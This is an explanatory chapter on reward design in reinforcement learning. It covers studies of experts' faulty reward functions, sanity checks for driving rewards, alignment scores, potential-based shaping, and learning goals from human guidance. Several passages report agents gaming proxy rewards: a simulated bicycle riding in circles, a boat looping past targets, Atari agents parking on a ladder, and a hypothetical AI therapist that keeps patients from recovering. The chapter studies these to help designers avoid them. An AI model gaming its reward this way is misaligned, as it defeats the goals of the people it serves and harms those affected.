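To see whether people overfit in practice, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. The experts came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. The ten with the best agents would each receive a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success, but 97% of the experts added rewards for intermediate steps.

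Of the 30 experts, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of the food and water, its best policy kept the agent fed for less time than possible. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions were valid, but only 47% were still valid with food and water in opposite corners. The experts faced Alice's problem of not knowing where Bob will be working, and many wrote a reward function that was correct only for the easier rooms.

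Of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier arrangements, 15 (68%) overfitted. An expert counted as overfitting if a reward function they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of the 15 rejected a reward function that scored about 138,000 with an algorithm called DDQN and chose one that scored about 1,000. This test is rather strict, since someone who only meant to use PPO has little reason to care about DDQN. The 53% is more worrying because those reward functions describe the wrong task, whichever learning algorithm is used.

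### Scoring steps and adding them up

The experts thought aloud while they worked, and the transcripts show where many of the invalid reward functions came from. About 83% of the experts ranked the four combinations from best to worst and scored them to match, but only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the scores over time.

One expert gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, which they reasoned was the best state, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty, which they reasoned was the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable as ratings of individual moments.

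A rough calculation shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent standing at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If it walks to the food and arrives without becoming thirsty, it can expect to eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning 1 per step instead of 0.3, a gain of about 7. But it then has to walk nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, earning about −1 per step instead of 0.3, a loss of about 12, so the trip isn't worth making. The expert had correctly judged that eating is better than drinking, but hadn't considered what the agent would earn on the way back.

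Knowing about the problem did not guarantee a valid reward function. Another expert remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this expert submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that combination, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

Earlier research found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by rating their behaviour, so it may be a common way of thinking about reward rather than a gap in these experts' education. Booth and colleagues conclude that a hand-written reward function is better treated as evidence of what its author wants than as an exact statement of it, which is the idea behind inverse reward design. But their study covers only one small grid world, and an hour is less time than a designer would normally spend.

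### Checks on published reward functions

Published reward functions have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and studied ten in detail. It introduced eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning sign.

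| Check | What to look for | Result or example from driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for ways of driving as well as for outcomes | Present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference mismatch | A higher return for behaviour that everyone considers worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | Gambles that people would reject | All 9 reward functions |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that increases the return | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
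| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward function ignores | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the rewards to help the agent learn | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Unreported details, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

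The preference check is simple enough for any designer to carry out. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher return.

Knox's slides show how this can happen. A car gains 1 for each of four steps of progress, then loses 1 when it crashes, for a return of 3. A car that stays parked has a return of 0. Each score is sensible on its own, since progress is good and crashing is bad, but the sum ranks the car that crashes above the one that stays parked. The designer has made the same mistake as the experts in Hungry Thirsty.

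The two reward functions that passed this check failed the next one, which concerns risk. For any reward function that ranks a crash below staying parked and staying parked below a safe arrival, some probability $p$ of arriving safely makes driving exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

With the returns of 0, 10 and −50 from earlier, $p$ is 5/6. The car should therefore drive if fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If the route is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this threshold is one collision every 55 km.

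Knox and colleagues compared the nine published reward functions for driving with estimates of how often Americans crash. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers and still be acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but a more accurate one would hardly close a gap that large. One of the nine reward functions came from a paper that presented its task as a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

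A designer might object that a realistic crash penalty would make learning impossible. Early in training the agent crashes constantly, so staying parked would earn more reward than driving, and the agent would never get practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the designer would write down the true reward function separately and wouldn't change it to suit the learner.

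They accept some trial and error. Watching an agent can show designers that they have misunderstood what they want, and changing the reward function to correct that makes it more accurate. Trial and error probably also explains why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward function before publishing it. It is much harder to notice by watching that a reward function tolerates too many crashes, especially if the agent is still learning and crashes often anyway.

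### Non-experts, goals and rewards

If experts write poor reward functions, it seems natural to let people state plain goals instead. *Goal Alignment* proposed this, arguing that people find goals easier. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this assumption on people who mostly had no training in AI.

Their main study had 30 participants, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half of them did a specification task. They watched three videos, which showed a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and wrote objectives that would produce the behaviour in each one. To state a goal, they selected facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". To write a reward function, they filled in a grid of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. Each of the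 15 participants wrote a goal and a reward function for each video, which gave 45 of each.

| Study | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main study (15 people, three tasks) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed which facts became false (5 people, three tasks) | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions (15 people, one task) | 67% | 67% |

The participants did much better with rewards in the main study, which surprised Rani and colleagues. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through. For example, participants would select "the robot is holding the suitcase" as well as the suitcase's final position, although the robot had put it down by the end. They included part of the procedure in the result, which made the combined goal impossible to achieve. This mistake matters less in a reward function, because holding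 the suitcase can add to the total score even if the robot is no longer holding it at the end.

The advantage of rewards disappeared once the videos made clear which facts had stopped being true. Only five people took part in that follow-up, so the difference between 73% and 67% is a single answer. The study therefore doesn't show that rewards are easier, but it doesn't support the assumption that goals are easier either.

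The other 15 participants in the main study did the task in reverse. They saw a goal or a reward function and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with reward functions.

People still preferred goals. In the specification task, 87% found goals easier to specify and 73% found them more intuitive. Writing a reward function took about 80% longer than specifying a goal, and participants rated it more demanding (12.7 versus 9.4 on a 0–20 scale).

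These results are compatible with Booth and colleagues' finding that experts often failed to write correct reward functions. Rani and colleagues compared two formats and found that people performed about the same with both. In the main study, 53% of the non-experts' reward functions were wrong, which happens to match the experts' failure rate in Hungry Thirsty.

The non-experts also had an easier job. Nothing in their tasks happened at random, and the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop collecting the same reward. Their reward function had to reproduce one behaviour, which they had just watched, in one environment. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent becomes thirsty at random, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the same four numbers have to work for every arrangement of food and water. Scoring each step by how good it seems in isolation causes the most trouble when an agent can repeat a step many times.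 That mistake mostly has little effect in tasks without loops, so neither study shows how non-experts would do in Hungry Thirsty.

### Measuring alignment before training

A designer who could see how well a reward function matches a person's ranking wouldn't need to train an agent to find out. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The person compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of gambles over trajectories. The designer then checks which member of each pair has the higher expected return, and computes a version of Kendall's tau:

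$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

The driving example has four items to rank: arriving, staying parked, crashing, and the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. They form six pairs. The reward function orders five of these as the person does and reverses one, ranking the gamble above staying parked. With no ties, the coefficient is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

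The coefficient needs only the person's comparisons, whereas some earlier measures required a correct reward function to compare against. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. The number of comparisons can also be manageable. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 trajectories were highly correlated with those based on 1,200.

To test whether it helps, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, presented as a domain expert's but generated from the true measure of success. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficients, this rose to 93%, and they found the work less demanding. The comparison doesn't include the time needed to produce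 the ranking.

Choosing between two reward functions is much easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of the reward function for *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which an agent must land a vehicle between two flags. Everyone watched 15 pairs of video clips, labelled with an expert's preferences, and could see the returns their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

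Agents trained on the reward functions from those six people touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five ($p = 0.042$). The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is what one near-perfect reward function and four near-total failures would produce. One more success in that group would therefore have changed the result considerably. The experiment is encouraging but needs repeating with more people. The job also remains laborious, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The paper goes on to automatically train reward models on the person's comparisons.

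A high coefficient shows agreement only on the pairs that the person compared. In the driving example, raising the crash penalty from 50 to 91 would correct the one mistaken pair and bring the coefficient to 1, but the car would still drive when its chance of crashing was nearly one in ten. Someone would have to think to ask about a smaller risk to discover this. The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight, so misranking two slightly different parking manoeuvres counts as much as preferring a crash to staying at home.

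### From objectives to weights

The coefficient evaluates an existing reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a three-step procedure for creating one, intended for non-experts.

The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until they reach an objective that matters for its own sake. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds a measurable quantity for each objective, such as the price or duration of the trip. This follows the advice to reward what you want achieved, not how.

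The second step removes redundancy. The designer draws a graph of which quantities cause which others and gives each one a weight, such as how hard it is to measure. A quantity counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard algorithm finds the selection with the lowest total weight that covers everything the designer cares about.

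The third step uses the person's preferences to determine the weights $w$ in the reward function $R(x) = w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the selected quantities. The person chooses between hypothetical trajectories, and each choice rules out some of the possible weights. In the carpet room, suppose each step has a reward of $-1$ and a muddy crossing has an unknown reward of $-m$. If the owner prefers a clean route to a muddy one that is 4 steps shorter, then $m$ is more than 4. If they prefer the muddy route when it saves 16 steps, $m$ is less than 16. Asking about a saving of 9 steps would narrow the range further. With several weights, the procedure selects each question so that either answer eliminates a large share of the remaining possibilities, which keeps the number of questions roughly proportional to the number of weights.

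Asking people about whole trajectories instead of asking for scores spares them from predicting how step-by-step rewards will add up, which many of the experts in Hungry Thirsty got wrong.

Shi and Knox report no experiments, with people or otherwise. Their guarantees concern the number of questions and the consistency of the resulting weights. For these guarantees, Shi and Knox assume that the designer can work out the causal graph, that a weighted sum of the selected quantities can represent the person's preferences, and that the person answers reliably.

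The early steps may be the weak point. One of the paper's own examples measures "minimise collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk (a sudden change in acceleration), but a heavy car can hit a pedestrian without much of either. The second step may also replace an outcome with its causes if those are easier to measure, so the designer could end up rewarding a way of achieving the goal rather than the goal itself. Asking more questions about the weights would not reveal the problem, because the hypothetical trajectories describe only the quantities the designer selected.

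## Passing on prior knowledge without changing the goal

Designers who reward intermediate steps usually know something true about the task. But a reward function doesn't distinguish rewards for what the designer wants from rewards based on what the designer knows, so an agent will pursue both. Separating the two takes effort, and whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much the prior knowledge helps.

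### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people by changing a game so that they could no longer use some of that knowledge. In their browser game, a character has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and reach a door. Nobody told the players what the goal was, and they saw no score while playing. Each version had 120 new players. The versions kept the same layout and shortest route but changed how the game looked or, in one case, how the ladders worked.

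| Version | What changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Odd ladders | Climbing required alternating left and right keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Semantics masked | Plain blocks replaced the key, door, ladders and dangers | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Affordances masked | Textures filled the empty space, hiding what players could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
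| Semantics reversed | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and ladders looked like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Similarity masked | Affordances masked, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects masked | Coloured blocks covered every platform, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All four masked | No visual knowledge of objects was any use | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors saved players a couple of minutes, but the more general idea that anything distinct from its background is worth visiting saved them more. When everything was masked, players moved around almost at random, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 because so many gave up.

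Some of this knowledge was really a guess about the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With semantics masked, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of 2018, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished that game in about 3,000 key presses, while the algorithm needed about 4 million. Masking semantics, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the algorithm, which had no prior knowledge of them, but masking similarity nearly doubled the steps it needed. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's convolutional neural network, a design with a built-in assumption that things that look alike are alike. The algorithm's designers had therefore given it one piece of prior knowledge by choosing that network.

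Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her. Reaching her ended the game before they could find rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward. Ideally, an agent would start with people's prior knowledge but still be able to discover when it is wrong.

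### A bonus for getting closer

The owner of the robot in the carpet room knows that moving closer to the door is a good way to reach it. Suppose they add a reward of 3 for every step that brings the robot nearer, on top of the −1 for each step and the 20 for arriving. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the robot gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can keep doing this. With no discounting and no time limit, the robot always earns more by pacing once more before leaving, however large the reward at the door. If the robot has 200 steps, the best policy is to pace for 196 of them and then drive to the door.

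Whether discounting prevents this depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Driving straight to the door has a higher return than pacing forever when $\gamma = 0.9$ (about 21 versus about 6), but a lower return when $\gamma = 0.99$ (about 27 versus about 51).

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes their account and reduces the problem to a loop of four states, in which a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction makes going round the loop better than reaching the goal.

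### Potential-based shaping

The bonus fails because the robot keeps it after stepping back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a form of shaping in which it has to pay the bonus back. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

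$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives at that state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the potential of the final state is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's choices don't affect its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

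In the carpet room, let the potential be −3 times the distance to the door, and let $\gamma = 1$. A step forward still earns $3 - 1 = 2$, but a step back now loses $3 + 1 = 4$, so the loop loses 2 in total, as it did before the owner added anything.

| Behaviour | Return as written | With a bonus of 3 for each step nearer | With a potential of −3 × distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | 16 | 28 | 28 |
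| Detour (six steps nearer, two further away) | 12 | 30 | 24 |
| Forward, back, then the direct route | 14 | 29 | 26 |

The potential adds 12 to every row, which keeps the order the same, while the plain bonus reverses it. With the potential, the direct route still scores 4 points higher, so the robot will muddy the carpet. Potential-based shaping preserves the goal as the reward function defines it, so it does not correct for anything the owner forgot to include.

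The same argument works from any state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that shaping shifts the value of any policy in the same way, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward function may make a worse policy look best unless it is based on a potential or is a rescaling, such as multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant. A plain bonus might work if the designer knows the environment well, but otherwise the bonus has to come from a potential.

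*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates. So although the designer delivers the prior knowledge as reward, it works like an initial estimate that experience can overwrite.

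### When the guarantee holds

The shaping term must use the agent's own discount factor, and the potential must depend only on the state. If $\gamma < 1$, a run can go on forever as long as the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ then approaches zero as $T$ grows. If $\gamma = 1$, every policy must eventually reach an end state.

Every end state also needs a potential of 0. Suppose a run in the carpet room also ends if the robot parks at a charging dock one step from its starting point, and the owner gives the dock a potential of 20 because it is a sensible place to be. Parking then has a return of $-1 + 20 + 12 = 31$, compared with 28 for reaching the door. If the dock has a potential of 0, the return for parking falls to 11. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rule also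 covers the state where a designer cuts off a training run after a fixed number of steps, which is easy to overlook.

Some researchers deliberately break the rule that the potential must be 0 at the end of a run. If only reaching the goal earns an ordinary reward, following the rule gives every failed run the same return, whether the agent nearly succeeded or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of a run, which gives up the guarantee but may speed up learning.

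Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change during training, although using these is no longer equivalent to choosing initial values. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that theory offers little guidance on how changing potentials interact with modern training methods. For example, many agents store past steps and reuse them for learning later. If the stored rewards were computed with an old potential, they may no longer cancel against the new ones.

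The theorem also doesn't guarantee that shaping will help. The ideal potential should be the true value of each state, $V^*(s)$, because the shaped reward is then 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other. Müller and Kudenko tried this in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned fast when its initial value estimates were 0, but with initial estimates of 1 or −1 it still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Initial estimates of 1 made every untried action look better than the ones the agent had tried, so it had to try them all, while estimates of −1 made the first actions it tried look good by comparison, even when they were poor.

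A similar problem can occur in a larger version of the carpet room. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose that the robot is 15 steps from the door. If it steps away, it receives $0.9 \times (-48) + 45 - 1 = 0.8$. A robot whose value estimates all started at 0 will then prefer stepping away to anything it hasn't tried. With enough exploration it will find that stepping forward earns 6.2, but the shaping initially sends it the wrong way. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states, which preserves the designer's ranking of those states. Their correction can create misleading rewards for ending a run, so it suits tasks with long runs better than tasks with short ones.

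### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for an intermediate step can do the greatest harm possible.

People want some things for their own sake (terminal goals) and others because they lead to something else (instrumental goals). Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

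Let $r$ be the reward function that expresses only terminal goals, and let $V_*(s)$ measure how much more reward than average an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. A proxy reward function $\hat r$ conflates the two if, for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*.$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale the proxy, while $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the proxy counts a state's promise entirely as reward.

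Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.
- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state has a large reward, $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and averages 0.97. The worst policy is to stay in the instrumental state, which averages −1.

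Now suppose the proxy gives 5 for the instrumental state and is otherwise correct. The agent collects 5 on every step if it stays there. If it moves on, it occasionally collects 100 but averages only about 1.03 per step. It therefore stays, and its true average is −1. The same happens with any proxy reward for the instrumental state above about 1, a hundredth of the terminal state's reward.

The theorem generalises this over $M$ and $\epsilon$. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ guarantee that every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1.

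This result is consistent with the shaping theorem. A designer can use the true value of each state as a potential without changing the best policy, but adding even a little of that value directly to the reward may leave the agent with the worst policy available. A potential rewards the agent for moving to a better state and penalizes it for moving back, whereas a reward for being in the state is given again on every step the agent spends there.

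Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive. The agent can't often visit some states with a high reward, and it can visit some states with a high value but a below-average reward any number of times. *Montezuma's Revenge* has both properties, because finishing the level ends the game and the agent must climb a ladder on its way to the key. Agents trained on a reward function learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded them for being close to success.

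Their hypothetical AI therapist would have the same incentive. Therapists treating obsessive compulsive disorder often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI's reward function includes a reward for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the AI maximises its reward by never asking for more than a minute. A sensible provider would notice this and correct it, but another instrumental goal might then cause the same problem.

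The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work. They also doubt that real reward functions mix reward and value in the exact proportions their definition requires. The Atari result suggests that looser mixtures can be harmful too, but we can't tell from it how common sensitive environments are.

### Demonstrations and advice on actions

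Prior knowledge can also bypass the reward function. An agent can copy a demonstration to get an initial policy, then improve that policy using the reward function.

A thesis by Suay (2016) tested a method of this kind on a simulated football exercise in which three players keep the ball from two others. Three teachers of differing skill each played 20 episodes, telling the player with the ball when to pass and to whom. Whichever teacher they had, agents that used the demonstrations ended up performing better than agents that learned from scratch.

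An agent that only copies does worse when the demonstrations are wrong or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues describe how small errors lead it into situations the demonstrator never met, where it makes larger errors. A person can help by supplying the right actions for the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent can also keep learning from reward, although starting from human examples can still hold it back. A Go program that learned entirely from its own games outperformed an earlier one that began by imitating expert players. However, the two programs also differed in other ways, and most tasks don't allow millions of practice games.

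Advice is more targeted, since the person comments on particular actions. In a method called Advise, the person labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the agent assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$. If action $a$ has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones in a given state, the probability that it is a good action is

$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1 - C)^{\Delta}}.$$

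The agent multiplies this by the probability that it would have chosen the action anyway, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot would take the carpet with probability 0.6 and the detour with probability 0.4, and that $C = 0.8$. After one "wrong" for the carpet and one "right" for the detour, the probability of the detour rises to $0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12)$, or about 73%. With $C = 0.5$, the labels would have no effect.

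The formula is robust to occasional labeling mistakes, because a few correct labels outweigh them, but much less so to false beliefs. An owner who wrongly thinks that the wheels slip on carpet will give the same mistaken label every time, and the formula treats each repetition as new evidence. After five "wrong" labels, $P_c$ for the carpet is about 0.001, so the robot will hardly ever test whether its wheels grip there.

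In another of Suay's experiments, the teacher could restrict which actions a humanoid robot considered next. This shortened training, especially when the robot had more states to explore. But a mistaken restriction prevents the robot from trying the right action at all, which makes it a particularly direct form of bad advice.

One way to make advice safe is to turn it into a potential over actions as well as states. But a potential that depends on the action takes a different amount off the value of each one, so the action with the highest learned value may no longer be the best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how a 2015 method was said to convert any advice into a safe potential, and how a 2022 paper showed that the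 conversion could change the best policy. The 2022 paper instead reduces the weight of the advice to zero by the end of training, so bad advice wastes time early on but doesn't affect the final policy.

### Subgoals

In the subgoal-guided agents that Zhang and colleagues describe, an upper level learns from a person which subgoal to choose, and a lower level learns how to reach it. If the person names a pointless subgoal, the lower level will learn to reach it efficiently, and the agent will keep pursuing it unless the upper level also learns from the reward.

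A potential can carry the same knowledge without obliging the agent to follow it. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. With $n$ flags collected, and $t$ as a rough estimate of the number of steps needed, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t.$$

Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$, and the agent can't collect a flag twice. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat race in which designers gave the agent a plain reward for hitting intermediate targets. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets, and never completed the lap.

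The flag grid works because its state records which flags the agent already has. When the state doesn't record such progress, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the potential depend on the history of states the agent has visited, and argues that the best policy doesn't change. A mistaken subgoal then attracts the agent early in training but loses its influence as the agent learns how much reward the detour loses.

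### Attention and features

The eye-tracking studies that Zhang and colleagues survey cover driving, preparing a meal and playing 20 Atari games. The agent often receives the person's gaze along with their actions, so it can concentrate on a few parts of a large image when it learns a policy. However, people look at things for many reasons. A driver may glance at an interesting shop, and may safely ignore a parked car that a robot with poorer vision would need to watch. An agent that discards whatever people don't look at could lose information that it needs and can't recover through practice.

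Eye movements indirectly convey which features of a task are important. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that robots should ask people about features before asking about any particular task. A feature is an aspect of the situation that a person may care about, such as a cup's angle or its distance from a laptop. Demonstrations convey features only implicitly, and a robot needs a great many demonstrations to work out which features explain the person's behaviour.

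People find it tedious to put a number on a feature in many states, and they do it imprecisely. They can instead give a feature trace by guiding the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, the owner in the carpet room might push the robot from the middle of the carpet to the bare floor. A neural network can learn "how much on the carpet" from such traces because it is trained to make the value fall along each one. Bobu and Peng report that earlier work with feature traces produced more robust reward functions with far less human effort.

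The robot uses the trace to learn a feature for recognising carpet, but the owner still has to show, through demonstrations or corrections, whether carpet is good, bad or irrelevant. The same feature can therefore work for several owners and tasks.

Mistakes about features are harder to undo than mistakes about actions. A robot with no feature for carpet must explain its owner's corrections in some other way, perhaps by concluding that the owner wants it to stay near the wall. Trial and error won't expose this mistake, since the robot can succeed at staying near the wall. Bobu and Peng suggest that the robot should check how well its features explain what the person does, and ask for help when none of them fits. But a poor fit might also mean that the person is clumsy, or that the robot learned a feature badly from too few traces. And if the set of features is very flexible, it can fit almost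 any correction, so the check never shows that a feature is missing.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Every channel described so far requires people to notice what they know and convey it. The players in the masked games had never listed what they knew about keys, ladders and gravity, and would have struggled to. Pretraining, which trains a model on a large body of general data before the task, can supply some of this knowledge. In a modest early use, researchers who taught agents to play Atari *Bowling* from human ratings first trained a network to compress images of the screen, so that the agent didn't also have to use the ratings to learn how to interpret those images.

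Models trained on images and text can contribute knowledge of the task itself. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses such a model to supply the potential function, which estimates how close each state is to the goal. The designer writes a reward for success and doesn't have to define a measure of progress. The method can also keep improving the potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma describes this line of work as using the model's preferences between trajectories to update the potential.

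The 1999 theorem is especially useful here because nobody can check everything a pretrained model has absorbed. If the model mistakes a decorative door for the exit, the potential will be wrong, but the best policy will not change. But an agent with a bad potential may learn more slowly than one with none, and in a large environment it may never find the best policy. A pretrained model would probably make the same assumption about the princess as the human players did, and an agent that followed the model closely would miss the hidden rewards too.

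Other researchers use pretrained models to write or revise the reward function. Bahrpeyma separates methods that replace the original reward from those that add to it, because the shaping theorem applies only when the original is kept. When a method replaces the reward, what the model has learned about how people usually do a task can become part of the agent's goal, and there may be no original reward function to compare the new one with.

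## Inferring the goal from demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback

Potential-based shaping preserves a goal already written as a reward function. If nobody can write a satisfactory reward function, an agent can estimate one from what people do, such as the route they take, the video clip they prefer, or the moment they reach for the off switch. Researchers call this reward learning and the resulting estimate a reward model.

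In reward learning, an agent infers a person's goal from their behaviour. It uses a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goal produces their behaviour, to find the goals that would have made the observed behaviour likely. If the human model is wrong, the agent can infer the wrong goal even from good data.

### Guidance as a choice

Jeon and colleagues showed that one human model covers many kinds of guidance. It treats whatever the person does as a choice, and it has three parts:

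- The options, $C$, are everything the person could have done instead. They may be explicit, as when someone picks one of two videos, or implicit, as when someone demonstrates a route and could have demonstrated any other.
- The grounding function, $\psi$, turns each option into a trajectory. The agent needs it because a reward function applies to trajectories and can't score a shove or a press of a button directly.
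- The choice is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value.

If $G_r$ is the return under reward function $r$, the probability that the person chooses option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G_r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, G_r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

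The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option. In between, they often make small mistakes but rarely make large ones.

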